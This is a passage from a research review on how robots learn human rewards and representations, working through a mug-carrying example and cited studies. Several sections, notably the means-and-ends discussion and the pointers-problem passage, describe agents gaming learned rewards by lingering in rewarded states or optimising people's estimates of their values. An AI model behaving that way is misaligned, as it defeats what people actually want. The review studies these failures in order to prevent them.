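*Value alignment* here means that the robot's reward agrees with the person's. Representation alignment determines whether the robot can express that reward. A robot without a height feature, for example, can't express the second person's reward. A robot and a person can also agree on choices without sharing features. The robot that relied on uprightness agreed with the person in the kitchen, but not after the room changed.

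A theoretical paper, *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), goes further and argues that aligning representations of the state must come first because any alignment of values depends on it. It acknowledges that current methods of training on human feedback work where people and machines already share enough of a representation. The mug example supports a weaker claim, that a missing feature does harm in proportion to how much a person cares about it. A robot without a height feature would work perfectly well for someone who didn't care about height.

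*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) bases its method on this distinction. Each user supplies only a few noisy preference labels, too few to learn a whole reward from, so the method first trains one network on everyone's trajectories to produce a shared representation. It then freezes the network and uses the labels to fit a separate reward for each group of similar users. Because the trajectories are unlabelled, the network gets no direct supervision about which features people care about.

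With several people, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn the union of everyone's features, match each person separately, or start from the union and then specialise. What it can't always do is give them all one reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse this problem for language models whose developers pool comparisons from many people. Their smallest example carries over to three mug paths. Path A goes wide of the laptop but high, path B is direct and low, and path C is wide and low. Three people share the features "wide" and "low" but weight them differently:

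| Person | Weight on "wide" | Weight on "low" | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | C, A, B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to rank A above itself. If the robot's representation contained only "wide", paths A and C would look identical. The conflict would disappear from the data, along with everything people had said about height.

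Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable loss splits into exactly these two parts, one from distinctions the representation leaves out and one from disagreements that no single reward can fit. A richer representation shrinks the first and tends to enlarge the second. In experiments on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. But a model can ignore extra dimensions, so adding them could never raise the total if the reward were fitted perfectly. The rise presumably comes from how the researchers fitted or restricted the reward. The example still shows that the right number of dimensions depends on who gives the data. Learning separate weights for each person removes the conflict, since each of the three rankings is consistent on its own.

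### Does a closer match help a machine learn values?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) provide the most direct test in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They avoided having to observe people's features by comparing similarities instead. In this sense, a machine's representation matches people's if they agree about which things are alike.

This standard differs from the formula. A robot with the features $(10x_1, x_2)$ has zero error under the formula because $F$ can undo the stretch. But differences in laptop distance dominate the robot's similarity judgments, so it may treat two situations as far apart when the person considers them close. This mismatch matters for a learner that judges new cases by their resemblance to old ones.

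Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee, and recruited 400 people online. Half rated how similar pairs of actions were, which gave over 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The other half rated individual actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and difficulty, with 20 people per scale. The researchers also obtained similarities for the same pairs from 20 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest, so none of the models matched people very closely.

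For each model, a simple learning agent used the model's similarities as a fixed representation and predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. For 1,000 steps, the agent chose among ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25 and received people's average rating of its choice, with a little noise, as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. Over 100 runs per model, the researchers recorded the average rating of the chosen actions and how many were "bad", meaning rated below 50.

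On the new actions, agents with more human-like similarities did better. For morality, Wynn and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between alignment and the average rating, and of −0.69 between alignment and the number of bad actions. On nine of the ten scales, the correlation with the average rating was between 0.23 and 0.63. The exception was difficulty, at −0.24, which they describe as not statistically significant. They suspect that people disagree too much about what is difficult for an average rating to mean much.

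The researchers had also predicted, from a simplified mathematical model, that getting the similarities between old and new actions right matters most. Consistent with this, the correlation for morality rose to 0.77 when they computed alignment only from pairs of one old and one new action, compared with 0.50 for pairs within the first set.

The evidence on safety during learning is weaker. In the first phase, the correlations with the average rating were only 0.08 to 0.36, and on four scales, including morality, better-aligned agents took more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that the additional bad actions had ratings just below 50, while severely bad actions became much rarer. Calling that "safer" is sensible, but the result then depends on the rating below which an action counts as bad. The significance levels also deserve caution, because correlations this small can be significant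 only if each run counts as a separate data point, and all the runs come from 20 sets of similarities.

Two further experiments help rule out the possibility that better language models have better similarities for some unrelated reason. In one, the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarities towards people's, and performance improved for every model. In the other, they based the similarities on the number of characters in each description. With these, the agent took an average of 594 bad actions out of 1,000 while learning morality, compared with 38 when it used people's similarities. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based similarities did better than people's during learning, so people's similarities are not better for every reward.

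Even so, people's similarity ratings may already contain their moral judgments. Someone may rate theft and favouritism as alike because both are wrong. An agent given those similarities would receive part of the answer along with the representation. The problem is extreme in the researchers' simulations, which computed the perfectly aligned similarities directly from the morality scores. One set of human similarities helped with nine scales, which is evidence against the benefit coming only from moral judgments in the ratings, though several of the scales, such as morality, integrity and compassion, overlap a good deal.

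Wynn and colleagues also had nine large language models choose actions directly from the text. The correlation between alignment and average rating fell to 0.1, mainly because most models averaged less than one bad action per run and had little room to improve. The researchers conclude that the task is too easy for such models. They describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient for value alignment. The data support this for simple agents and for ratings averaged across people in the United States.

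The following year, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) tested the four requirements on individual people's preferences. In the study, 25 people customised the animations, sounds and head movements that a small home robot uses to show what it is doing. The researchers trained embeddings on which options people tried out and which they ignored. They then had 42 other people rank such behaviours, and used the rankings to compare these embeddings with ones trained without human choices.

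Because $\phi_H$ can't be observed, this approach instead measures how well a robot can predict someone's rankings from a given representation. Dennler and colleagues measured completeness by the accuracy of a flexible neural network on rankings it had not seen. They measured ease of recovery by how quickly a linear reward approached the person's favourite, and minimality by repeating this with only eight dimensions. They tested intelligibility by checking whether a person's favourite lay close to a known example that the robot could use as an explanation.

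Embeddings trained on people's choices gave the best linear rewards in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered three types of behaviour and five sizes of embedding. They also did best with eight dimensions for all three types. On the measure of completeness, they came first for animations and sounds, but a random, untrained network did equally well for head movements. A random network can preserve most of the information in its input without arranging it usefully, like the single number $x_1 + 2x_2$. For head movements, then, the human input made people's preferences easier to learn with a linear reward without making more information available.

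## When people act on a simplified view of the task

The measures in the previous section compare a robot's features with a fixed set of human ones. But people rarely keep everything they care about in mind at once. Someone carrying a mug across a crowded table may plan around the laptop and forget the papers beside it. If the mug then passes over the papers, a robot that assumes the person considered everything will infer that they don't mind the papers getting wet.

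### How people choose what to leave out

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, set out a theory of this behaviour called *value-guided construal*. A construal is the simplified model of a task that a person plans with at a given moment. According to the theory, people choose the construal with the highest *value of representation*:

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

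Here $c$ is the set of causes and effects that the person takes into account, and $\pi_c$ is the plan that would be best if there were no others. $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan turns out in the real world, and $|c|$, the size of the set, stands for mental effort. Someone who drags a coffee table across the living room without thinking about the couch behind them may have a perfect plan for a room without a couch, but backing into the couch lowers $U(\pi_c)$.

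In the mug example, suppose that the effort of keeping an object in mind is equivalent to losing 1 unit of reward, and that anyone who ignores the laptop takes the direct path. The first person, who cares strongly about laptop distance, gains 2 by taking the wide path instead, so thinking about the laptop is worth the effort. Also thinking about a fruit bowl that isn't in the way would take the same effort again and gain nothing. The second person, who mainly wants the mug low, would gain only 0.25 from the wide path, so they ignore the laptop and take the direct path, even though they would slightly prefer the wide one.

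Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes of seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. For each maze, the researchers worked out the best route for each of the 128 subsets of the obstacles, scored those routes in the real maze and calculated how likely each obstacle was to be in a person's construal. People were generally more aware of the obstacles the theory predicted they would include.

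To test whether people simply remembered what they had looked at or passed close to, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. They also ran two control groups. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them. After the researchers accounted for both groups' answers, the theory still helped predict what the planners remembered. In another version, people had to hover over obstacles to reveal them, and the theory predicted which ones they looked at and for how long.

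This is good evidence that people leave things out even when they can see everything, but it doesn't explain how they choose a construal. Comparing all 128 subsets takes far more computation than planning once with the full maze, and Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do this.

Experience also affects what people notice. For example, a driver from southern California might overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would notice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) added a bias term to the theory to account for such differences. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases in a simple grid world and tried to recover the biases from 125 drives per driver. A bias about traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, was easier to recover than one about parked cars, which carried a large penalty.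 When the penalty for a mistake is very large, the value of noticing the object outweighs the bias, so the bias has little effect on the driver's behaviour.

### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Banerjee and colleagues' method works from a known reward and infers only the driver's attention. A robot learning what someone wants usually knows neither. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, therefore infer both from the same behaviour:

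$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T)$$

The dynamics of a task, $T$, are the rules for how actions change the state. The person plans with a simplified version, $\tilde T$. Standard IRL assumes the two are the same and searches only over rewards $R$.

In the main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows concludes that she prefers fast food.

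Rane and colleagues modeled this with three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blocks stand in the way, and some have a notch, shown as a lighter square, that people can walk through. One simulated demonstrator prefers pink but treats every block as solid. They go to pink in the one maze where they can reach it without using a notch, and to yellow in the other two. The model that infers only the reward confidently concludes that they prefer yellow. The joint model correctly infers that they prefer pink.

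To see why, suppose for simplicity that a person who thinks both goals are reachable picks their favourite 95% of the time, and a person who thinks only one is reachable always picks that one.

| Explanation | Probability of choosing pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't notice them | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
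| Prefers yellow, doesn't notice them | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

If all four explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the person prefers pink is about 91%. A model that assumes everyone notices the notches includes only two of the explanations and gives a 95% probability that they prefer yellow. If the maze where pink is reachable without a notch were removed, the joint model would also favor yellow, at about 65%, because someone who sees no way to reach pink goes to yellow whatever they prefer. Rane and colleagues' model uses the whole path, so a long detour around a notch can also show that the person didn't notice it.

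The researchers then showed the paths of four simulated demonstrators to 100 people and asked which goal each demonstrator preferred. 70% answered correctly for the demonstrator who preferred pink but didn't notice the notches, compared with 98% or 99% for each of the other three. People's average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the reward-only model's.

Those correlations rest on only four data points each. The instructions also told participants that people might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. The study shows that most people can take a construal into account after such a hint, though 30% still got the hard case wrong. It doesn't show how often people consider construals unprompted.

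### How much can ignoring the construal cost?

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the damage. It compares how well a learner does on the real task when it models the construal and when it doesn't:

$$\text{performance gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later, and $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. The last term measures the mismatch between the real and construed dynamics. For each state and action, it adds up the differences in the probabilities of all next states, then takes the largest total. It ranges from 0 when the dynamics are identical to 2 when the person expects something that never happens.

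With a discount of 0.9, the fraction is $0.9/0.1^2 = 90$ times the largest reward. But total discounted reward always lies between −10 and 10 times the largest reward, because $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20 times the largest reward. The formula adds information only if the mismatch is below $20/90$, or about 0.22. At that level, the person misplaces at most 11 percentage points of probability for any action.

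A notch that someone mistakes for a solid wall has a mismatch of 2, because the person expects to stay in place but would actually move. The formula then allows a gap of 180 times the largest reward, which is nine times the largest gap possible. A single such notch has this effect even in a corner of the maze nobody visits, because the formula uses the worst mismatch anywhere. For the formula to give an informative limit, the mismatch has to be below $2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is only about 0.02 at a discount of 0.99. The result guarantees that nearly correct construals do limited harm when the discount is low enough, but it doesn't show that large errors will occur. The evidence for those comes from the mazes.

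### Inattention and indifference

A person can also know about the laptop and care about it, but fail to control the mug's distance from it while demonstrating, perhaps because keeping the cup upright takes all their attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, propose a method for this case called *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying*. Instead of using one rationality parameter for the whole person, they give each feature its own:

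$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is how reliably the person's demonstrations reflect feature $i$. As with a single $\beta$, behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the feature's weight. For laptop distance, a person with $\beta_i = 0.1$ and $\theta_i = 5$ cares a lot about the feature but barely attends to it, while a person with $\beta_i = 1$ and $\theta_i = 0.5$ attends to it fully but cares little. Both products are 0.5, so if two paths differ only by 0.5 in laptop distance, both people choose the more distant one 56% of the time. But a robot should act differently for them, because taking the more distant path is worth 2.5 to the first person and only 0.25 to the second.

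To tell which features a person controls, the robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the person controls the distance to the laptop, that distance should be similar in each demonstration; otherwise it should vary. To find out how much variation is normal, the researchers simulate demonstrators pursuing each possible subset of the features.

Suppose laptop distance typically has a variance of 0.01 when people control it and 0.04 when they don't. If its variance across ten demonstrations is 0.03, the evidence favours "not controlled" by about 49 to 1. If the variance is 0.01, the evidence favours "controlled" by about 17 to 1. These odds assume that sample variances follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, which Merker and colleagues found to be roughly true. The robot combines this evidence across all the features and picks the most probable set of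 poorly demonstrated ones.

The variance test can't distinguish inattention from indifference, since both make a feature vary. It can also fail when a feature stays constant for a reason other than the person's intent. If the furniture forces every demonstration past the laptop at the same distance, the variance is low and the robot treats the distance as deliberate. Merker and colleagues name limited training situations as one cause of poor demonstrations, and the test is weakest when such a limit keeps a feature constant.

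The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. Someone who cares about the laptop can now control the distance, while someone who doesn't should, in principle, continue to let it vary.

**Reweighting.** Finally, the robot fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations but assumes the person paid attention to different features in the original and new ones. For the feature it asked about, it uses a low $\beta_i$ in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones. For the other features, it does the reverse. The information a demonstration provides about a feature grows roughly with the square of $\beta_i$. If the low value is 0.1 and the high value is 1, ten original demonstrations together provide about a tenth as much information about laptop distance as one new demonstration.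 The new demonstrations therefore largely determine the weight on laptop distance, and the original ones largely determine the other weights.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. It received ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five more. Asking about the features the variance test picked out generally worked better than asking about random ones, though the advantage varied. When the simulated person had ignored height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights. The advantage largely held after the researchers added four irrelevant features and had a language model filter them out. These conditions favoured the method, because the simulated people followed the same formula the robot used to interpret their behaviour.

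The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed the path it currently rated best (a rollout), or named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test trajectories.

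| Request | Mean change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Rollout | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but only the explanation condition used the reweighting. Without the reweighting, the change after explanations was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the reweighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The measured benefit therefore depends on the reweighting, and the explanation may contribute mainly by justifying it, since a robot that has named a feature has some reason to assume that people attended to that feature. Participants reported focusing on the named feature, but after a rollout they often misidentified the problem.

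The study also made the robot's task easier than it would be in a home. The researchers supplied the four candidate features, and the explanation always named the right one. They told participants to care about all four, so the study couldn't test whether the method recognises indifference. People also interpreted the request differently. When the robot mentioned distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking people whether the feature matters to them, which would address indifference more directly than another demonstration.

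### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

The ambiguity between $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ is one case of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and gaps in knowledge. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, and for any reward, some planner produces exactly that behaviour.

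When Alice walks to the fast-food restaurant, at least three absurd explanations fit perfectly:

- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to take exactly the steps she takes, each for its own sake.
- She wants to avoid every one of those steps and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Watching a person in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

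Preferring the simplest explanation of Alice's behaviour, the natural response, probably wouldn't pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a program for any explanation, including the true one, a short extra instruction runs its planner on its reward and gives Alice's behaviour. Another turns that behaviour into a reward of 1 for each step she would take and 0 for anything else. The absurd explanation, in which she wants each step for its own sake, therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the true one does. Its program is probably much shorter, because the true explanation has to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it.

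Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length to the explanation, so simplicity can't even distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

To rule these explanations out, a learner needs beliefs that don't come from observing behaviour, about what people plausibly want and how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The methods above already rely on some. Rane and colleagues' joint model assumes that people plan well given what they notice, and that the notches are the only thing they might miss. Merker and colleagues don't allow $\beta_i$ to be negative. Without that rule, $\beta_i = -1$ and $\theta_i = -0.5$ would fit just as well as $\beta_i = 1$ and $\theta_i = 0.5$, and the robot couldn't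 tell whether the person wanted the mug near the laptop or far from it.

Asking people doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour. If Alice says she didn't know the building was unlocked, the robot has to assume that she is being honest and remembers correctly. That is usually safer than assuming she knew about every unlocked building in the city.

### Which representation should the robot learn?

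A robot could learn the representation a person acts on, or the one they would endorse if they knew and considered more. To predict what the person will do next, it needs the one they act on. If Alice doesn't know about the unlocked building, a robot that expects her to walk through it will wait in the wrong place.

A robot that fetches her breakfast should use her construal only to work out that she prefers the bakery. It should then plan with the real map and go through the building. The robot should also consider things people leave out to save effort. The person who ignored the laptop did so because the effort of thinking about it (1) outweighed the benefit (0.25). The robot can measure the distance without that effort, so it should take the path they would slightly prefer. But it first has to learn about that preference, which their behaviour didn't reveal.

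Asking for comparisons may not reveal it either. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that few people think about. If the pictures don't draw attention to it, the person will rank that world about as highly as one without the genocide, though they would much prefer the latter. According to *the pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement of the argument, an AI that relies on such rankings will optimise people's estimates of their values instead of the values themselves. Similarly, someone who compares videos filmed from the front can't see how close the mug passes to a laptop behind it.

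The essay's subtitle describes human values as a function of "latent variables", the quantities in a person's model of the world that they don't observe directly. Such a quantity may have no counterpart in the robot's model. Suppose someone keeps hot drinks away from their phone because they believe that rising steam slowly ruins it. The robot's sensors can measure steam and distance, but if the person is wrong, there is no steam damage to measure. The robot could follow the person's rule anyway, or try to work out what they would want if they knew that steam doesn't damage the phone.

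That second option is less clear than it sounds, because people's considered views depend on how they reach them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes the values people report, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. A robot could therefore influence what a person endorses by choosing which facts to mention. This hardly matters in cases like the unlocked building, where one uncontroversial fact changes the plan. The robot can tell Alice about the building and see where she goes. But when beliefs are closely tied to someone's values, there may be no single informed view for the robot to learn.

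### Means and ends

Someone may value a feature only as a means to something else, even if they attend to it and openly endorse it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If they enjoy vegetables, an assistant should cook more of them. If they dislike vegetables but want to be healthy, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

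Reward learning can confuse the reward for being in a state with the state's *value*, which is the future reward people expect from it. This can happen because people often judge a short clip by where it seems to be leading, while the standard comparison model assumes that they count only the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also add the reward they expect afterwards, and compare single steps, the standard method learns each state's value as its reward, even with unlimited data.

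A three-state example shows how much harm a wrongly learned reward can do. An agent spends an average of 100 steps in a waiting state with no reward, passes through a middle state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 100, and returns to waiting. One round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the middle state +2 because it leads to the goal. A full round then appears to earn 102 in 102 steps, or 1 per step, while staying in the middle state appears to earn 2 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

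This happens because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay in the middle state for any length of time. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this example, but they point to similar behaviour in a 2018 Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

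In the mug example, keeping the mug far from the laptop is probably also a means to an end. The person wants a dry laptop, and keeping the mug away from it saves them from thinking about how coffee spills. If the robot earns reward for distance at every step and the task ends on delivery, it may earn the most reward by holding the mug in a far corner and never delivering it. Fixing the length of the trajectory prevents this, but the robot will still take needless detours when the mug is empty. A few demonstrations with an empty mug could show whether the person cares about the distance itself or the risk of a spill. If they move the empty mug directly past the laptop, that is evidence that they care about the risk of a spill.

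## The case for learning the representation before the reward

Someone teaching a robot at home has limited time. They could spend all of it on demonstrations and let the robot work out features and weights together, or spend some of it teaching the features first. Bobu and Wiggert's group call the second approach "divide and conquer". Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, apply it to learning all the features at once from judgments of similarity. The case for it rests on four claims:

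1. The features people care about vary less across tasks, situations and people than the weights do.
2. Demonstrations and other task input reveal little about which features matter.
3. Some other kind of input reveals more, at an effort people will accept.
4. Once the robot has the right features, a few examples are enough to learn the weights.

If all four are true, people should teach the features first, because the effort pays off again in every later task.

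### Shared features, changing weights

Bobu and Liu's group describe a person who wants their favourite mug carried low, so that it won't break if the robot drops it. On another day, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, and the same person wants the arm well above the table. They usually want coffee kept away from the laptop, but an espresso can go right beside it to leave the rest of the table free. The weights on height and laptop distance change sign from day to day, while the features stay the same. The reason for the change, such as whose mug it is, may not be part of the robot's state.

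But people don't always use the same features. The construals in the previous section leave out different things on different occasions, and one person may care about a phone that another never thinks about. If the robot learns the union of everyone's features, we can make the weaker but easier to defend claim that this combined list changes more slowly than the weights. But a longer list means more weights to learn and more possible spurious correlations. And if a robot has one owner and one task, sharing features across people and tasks saves nothing, so the case depends on the other three claims.

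If people are to share features, enough of them have to help teach them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study this for language models. Their method learns a common set of features from many people's comparisons of written answers, then freezes the features and fits only the weights for each new person. They prove a limit on the gap between a model's error on the comparisons collected and its error across the whole population:

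$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right]$$

Here $m$ people each answer $n$ comparisons. $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the model's error varies across one person's answers, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much its average error varies from person to person. The number $g$ depends on how certain we want to be and is about 3.7 for 95% certainty. Errors lie between 0 and 1.

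If the two variances are 0.05 and 0.01, then 1,000 comparisons from 10 people give a limit of 0.27, while one comparison from each of 1,000 people gives 0.02. Unlimited answers from the same 10 people would barely lower the 0.27 limit. This formula applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. Barreto and colleagues prove a looser version for a model chosen by training, and that version depends on the number of people in the same way. Features learned in a few households may therefore suit a new household badly. The proof covers only comparisons, but there is no obvious reason why similarity judgments from a few people would avoid this problem.

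### What several tasks can reveal

Bobu and Wiggert's group point out that someone who demonstrates carrying a cup around a laptop might just like upright cups or curved paths. But input from a variety of tasks is much more informative, which is a serious objection to the second claim.

Suppose a robot measures laptop distance $x_1$, height $x_2$ and room brightness $x_3$. With enough data, it learns that one person's reward is $4x_1 - x_2$. A representation with a single feature, $4x_1 - x_2$, could explain that reward. When the robot also learns that a second person's reward is $0.5x_1 - 4x_2$, it can tell that the representation needs two features and that neither includes brightness. It still can't tell whether those features are distance and height or two mixtures of them, but it doesn't need to if the reward is linear.

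So the claim is true of one task or several similar ones, but not of task input in general. Learning features from many tasks requires people whose weights differ and enough data from each. In one simulation by Bobu and Liu's group, dividing a fixed number of comparisons among 50 simulated people gave worse features than an untrained network, while dividing them among 10 worked better. The situations also have to vary, however different the people are. In the kitchen, even a thousand people with different preferences wouldn't make it possible to tell laptop distance and uprightness apart.

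### The cost of teaching features

When a person moves the arm steadily away from the laptop, each state should be farther from the laptop than the states before it. A feature trace of 50 states therefore provides 1,225 ordered pairs. Many are nearly redundant because neighbouring states are almost the same, but one trace still gives much more information about the feature than a single comparison would.

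Similarity judgments, in which a person sees three trajectories and picks the two most alike, have a different advantage. They can reflect features that matter in the person's other tasks, while a preference gives no information about features that the current task ignores. The gain can't come mainly from the amount of information per answer, because a choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two trajectories.

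Bobu and Liu's group needed several hundred similarity judgments to learn a useful representation in the more realistic of their two simulations. Some people in their user study found it hard to trade off features when judging similarity, for instance when one pair of paths matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. In such cases, their answers may have depended on which feature mattered more to them, which would make the judgments partly task input.

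The usual reply is that people make this effort only once. If 1,000 similarity judgments reduce the comparisons needed for each new task from 150 to 50, the comparisons saved equal the judgments made after ten tasks. Ten people who share the judgments would reach that point after one task each. The reply assumes that those ten people share features, so it depends on the first claim.

### How many examples the weights need

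In ordinary linear regression, each unknown weight adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the average squared error, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. A learner that fits a weight to each of $d$ raw measurements has an error of about $\sigma^2 d/n$. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, show how much a shared representation can help. Their learner first uses $T$ other tasks, with $n_1$ examples each, to learn a map from the raw measurements to $k$ features. It then learns $k$ weights from the $n_2$ examples of a new task. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the two error bounds are:

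$$\text{without shared features: } \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n_2} \qquad\qquad \text{with shared features: } \sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2}\right)$$

The map has $dk$ entries, and the learner can use all $n_1T$ examples from the other tasks to estimate them.

In the similarity experiments with a simulated arm, each trajectory has 21 states of 97 numbers, or 2,037 raw dimensions, but the simulated person's reward depends on only four features. Suppose there are eight other tasks with 20,370 examples each.

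| Method | Weights to learn for the new task | Error bound with 40 examples | Examples needed for a bound of $0.15\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 2,037 | $51\sigma^2$ | 13,580 |
| Shared features | 4 | $0.15\sigma^2$ | 40 |

Regression on the raw measurements has no unique solution with 40 examples and 2,037 unknowns. The shared features reduce the labels needed for the new task by a factor of about 340. But the other eight tasks required 162,960 labels in total, so the method is worthwhile only if those labels already exist or many more tasks will follow.

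The theorem assumes that the label in every task is a linear function of the same $k$ features, plus independent Gaussian noise, and that the features are linear in the raw measurements. The other tasks must together cover all the features. If they all depended only on laptop distance, the learner would learn nothing about height. Their inputs must also vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. There must be at least $2k$ other tasks, each with many more examples than raw dimensions. Here that means at least eight tasks with well over 2,037 examples each.

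Laptop distance isn't a linear function of joint angles, so the assumption of linear features fails for a real arm. Du and colleagues prove a second theorem for nonlinear features, assuming every task has the same input distribution. In that theorem, $dk$ is replaced by a measure of how flexible the feature functions are, and the term $k/n_2$ stays the same.

That last term supports the fourth claim, that with the right features the number of examples needed grows with $k$, not $d$. Du's learner gets its features from ordinary labels on other tasks, so the other term gives no special support to feature traces or similarity judgments, and the theorem, if anything, supports multi-task learning.

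### From regression to human choices

A regression label is a number, while a comparison shows only which of two options the person chose. In the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the information that one comparison gives about a weight is $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in the feature, where $p$ is the probability of the person's more likely choice. For the wide and direct paths in the mug example, $p$ is 0.88 and the difference in laptop distance is 0.5, so the information is about 0.026. After 20 such comparisons, the standard error on the weight of 4 is about 1.4, and after 100 it is about 0.6. So even one weight on a perfectly known feature can take many comparisons to estimate precisely. The robot may not need that precision, since weights of 3 and 5 both favour the wide path. It can also ask about more informative pairs.

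The noise is also different, because errors that come from planning with a simplified construal do not average out as examples accumulate, the way independent errors would. The examples are also not independent draws, because the person chooses what to demonstrate and neighbouring states in a trajectory are nearly identical.

The bounds also measure success by average error in situations like those in the new task's data. But a robot maximises the learned reward, which can take it into unusual situations where the reward is wrong, as with the arm that learned to spin in Tien's experiments. The ratio of 2,037 to 4 is a good reason to expect that a person will have to give far fewer demonstrations, but it doesn't predict the number.

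### Rivals that learn features from task input

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) builds features from demonstrations. An engineer supplies a large collection of simple component features, and the algorithm joins the relevant ones into logical combinations, such as "near the laptop and not near the table". The robot can reuse the resulting reward in any new environment where the components still make sense.

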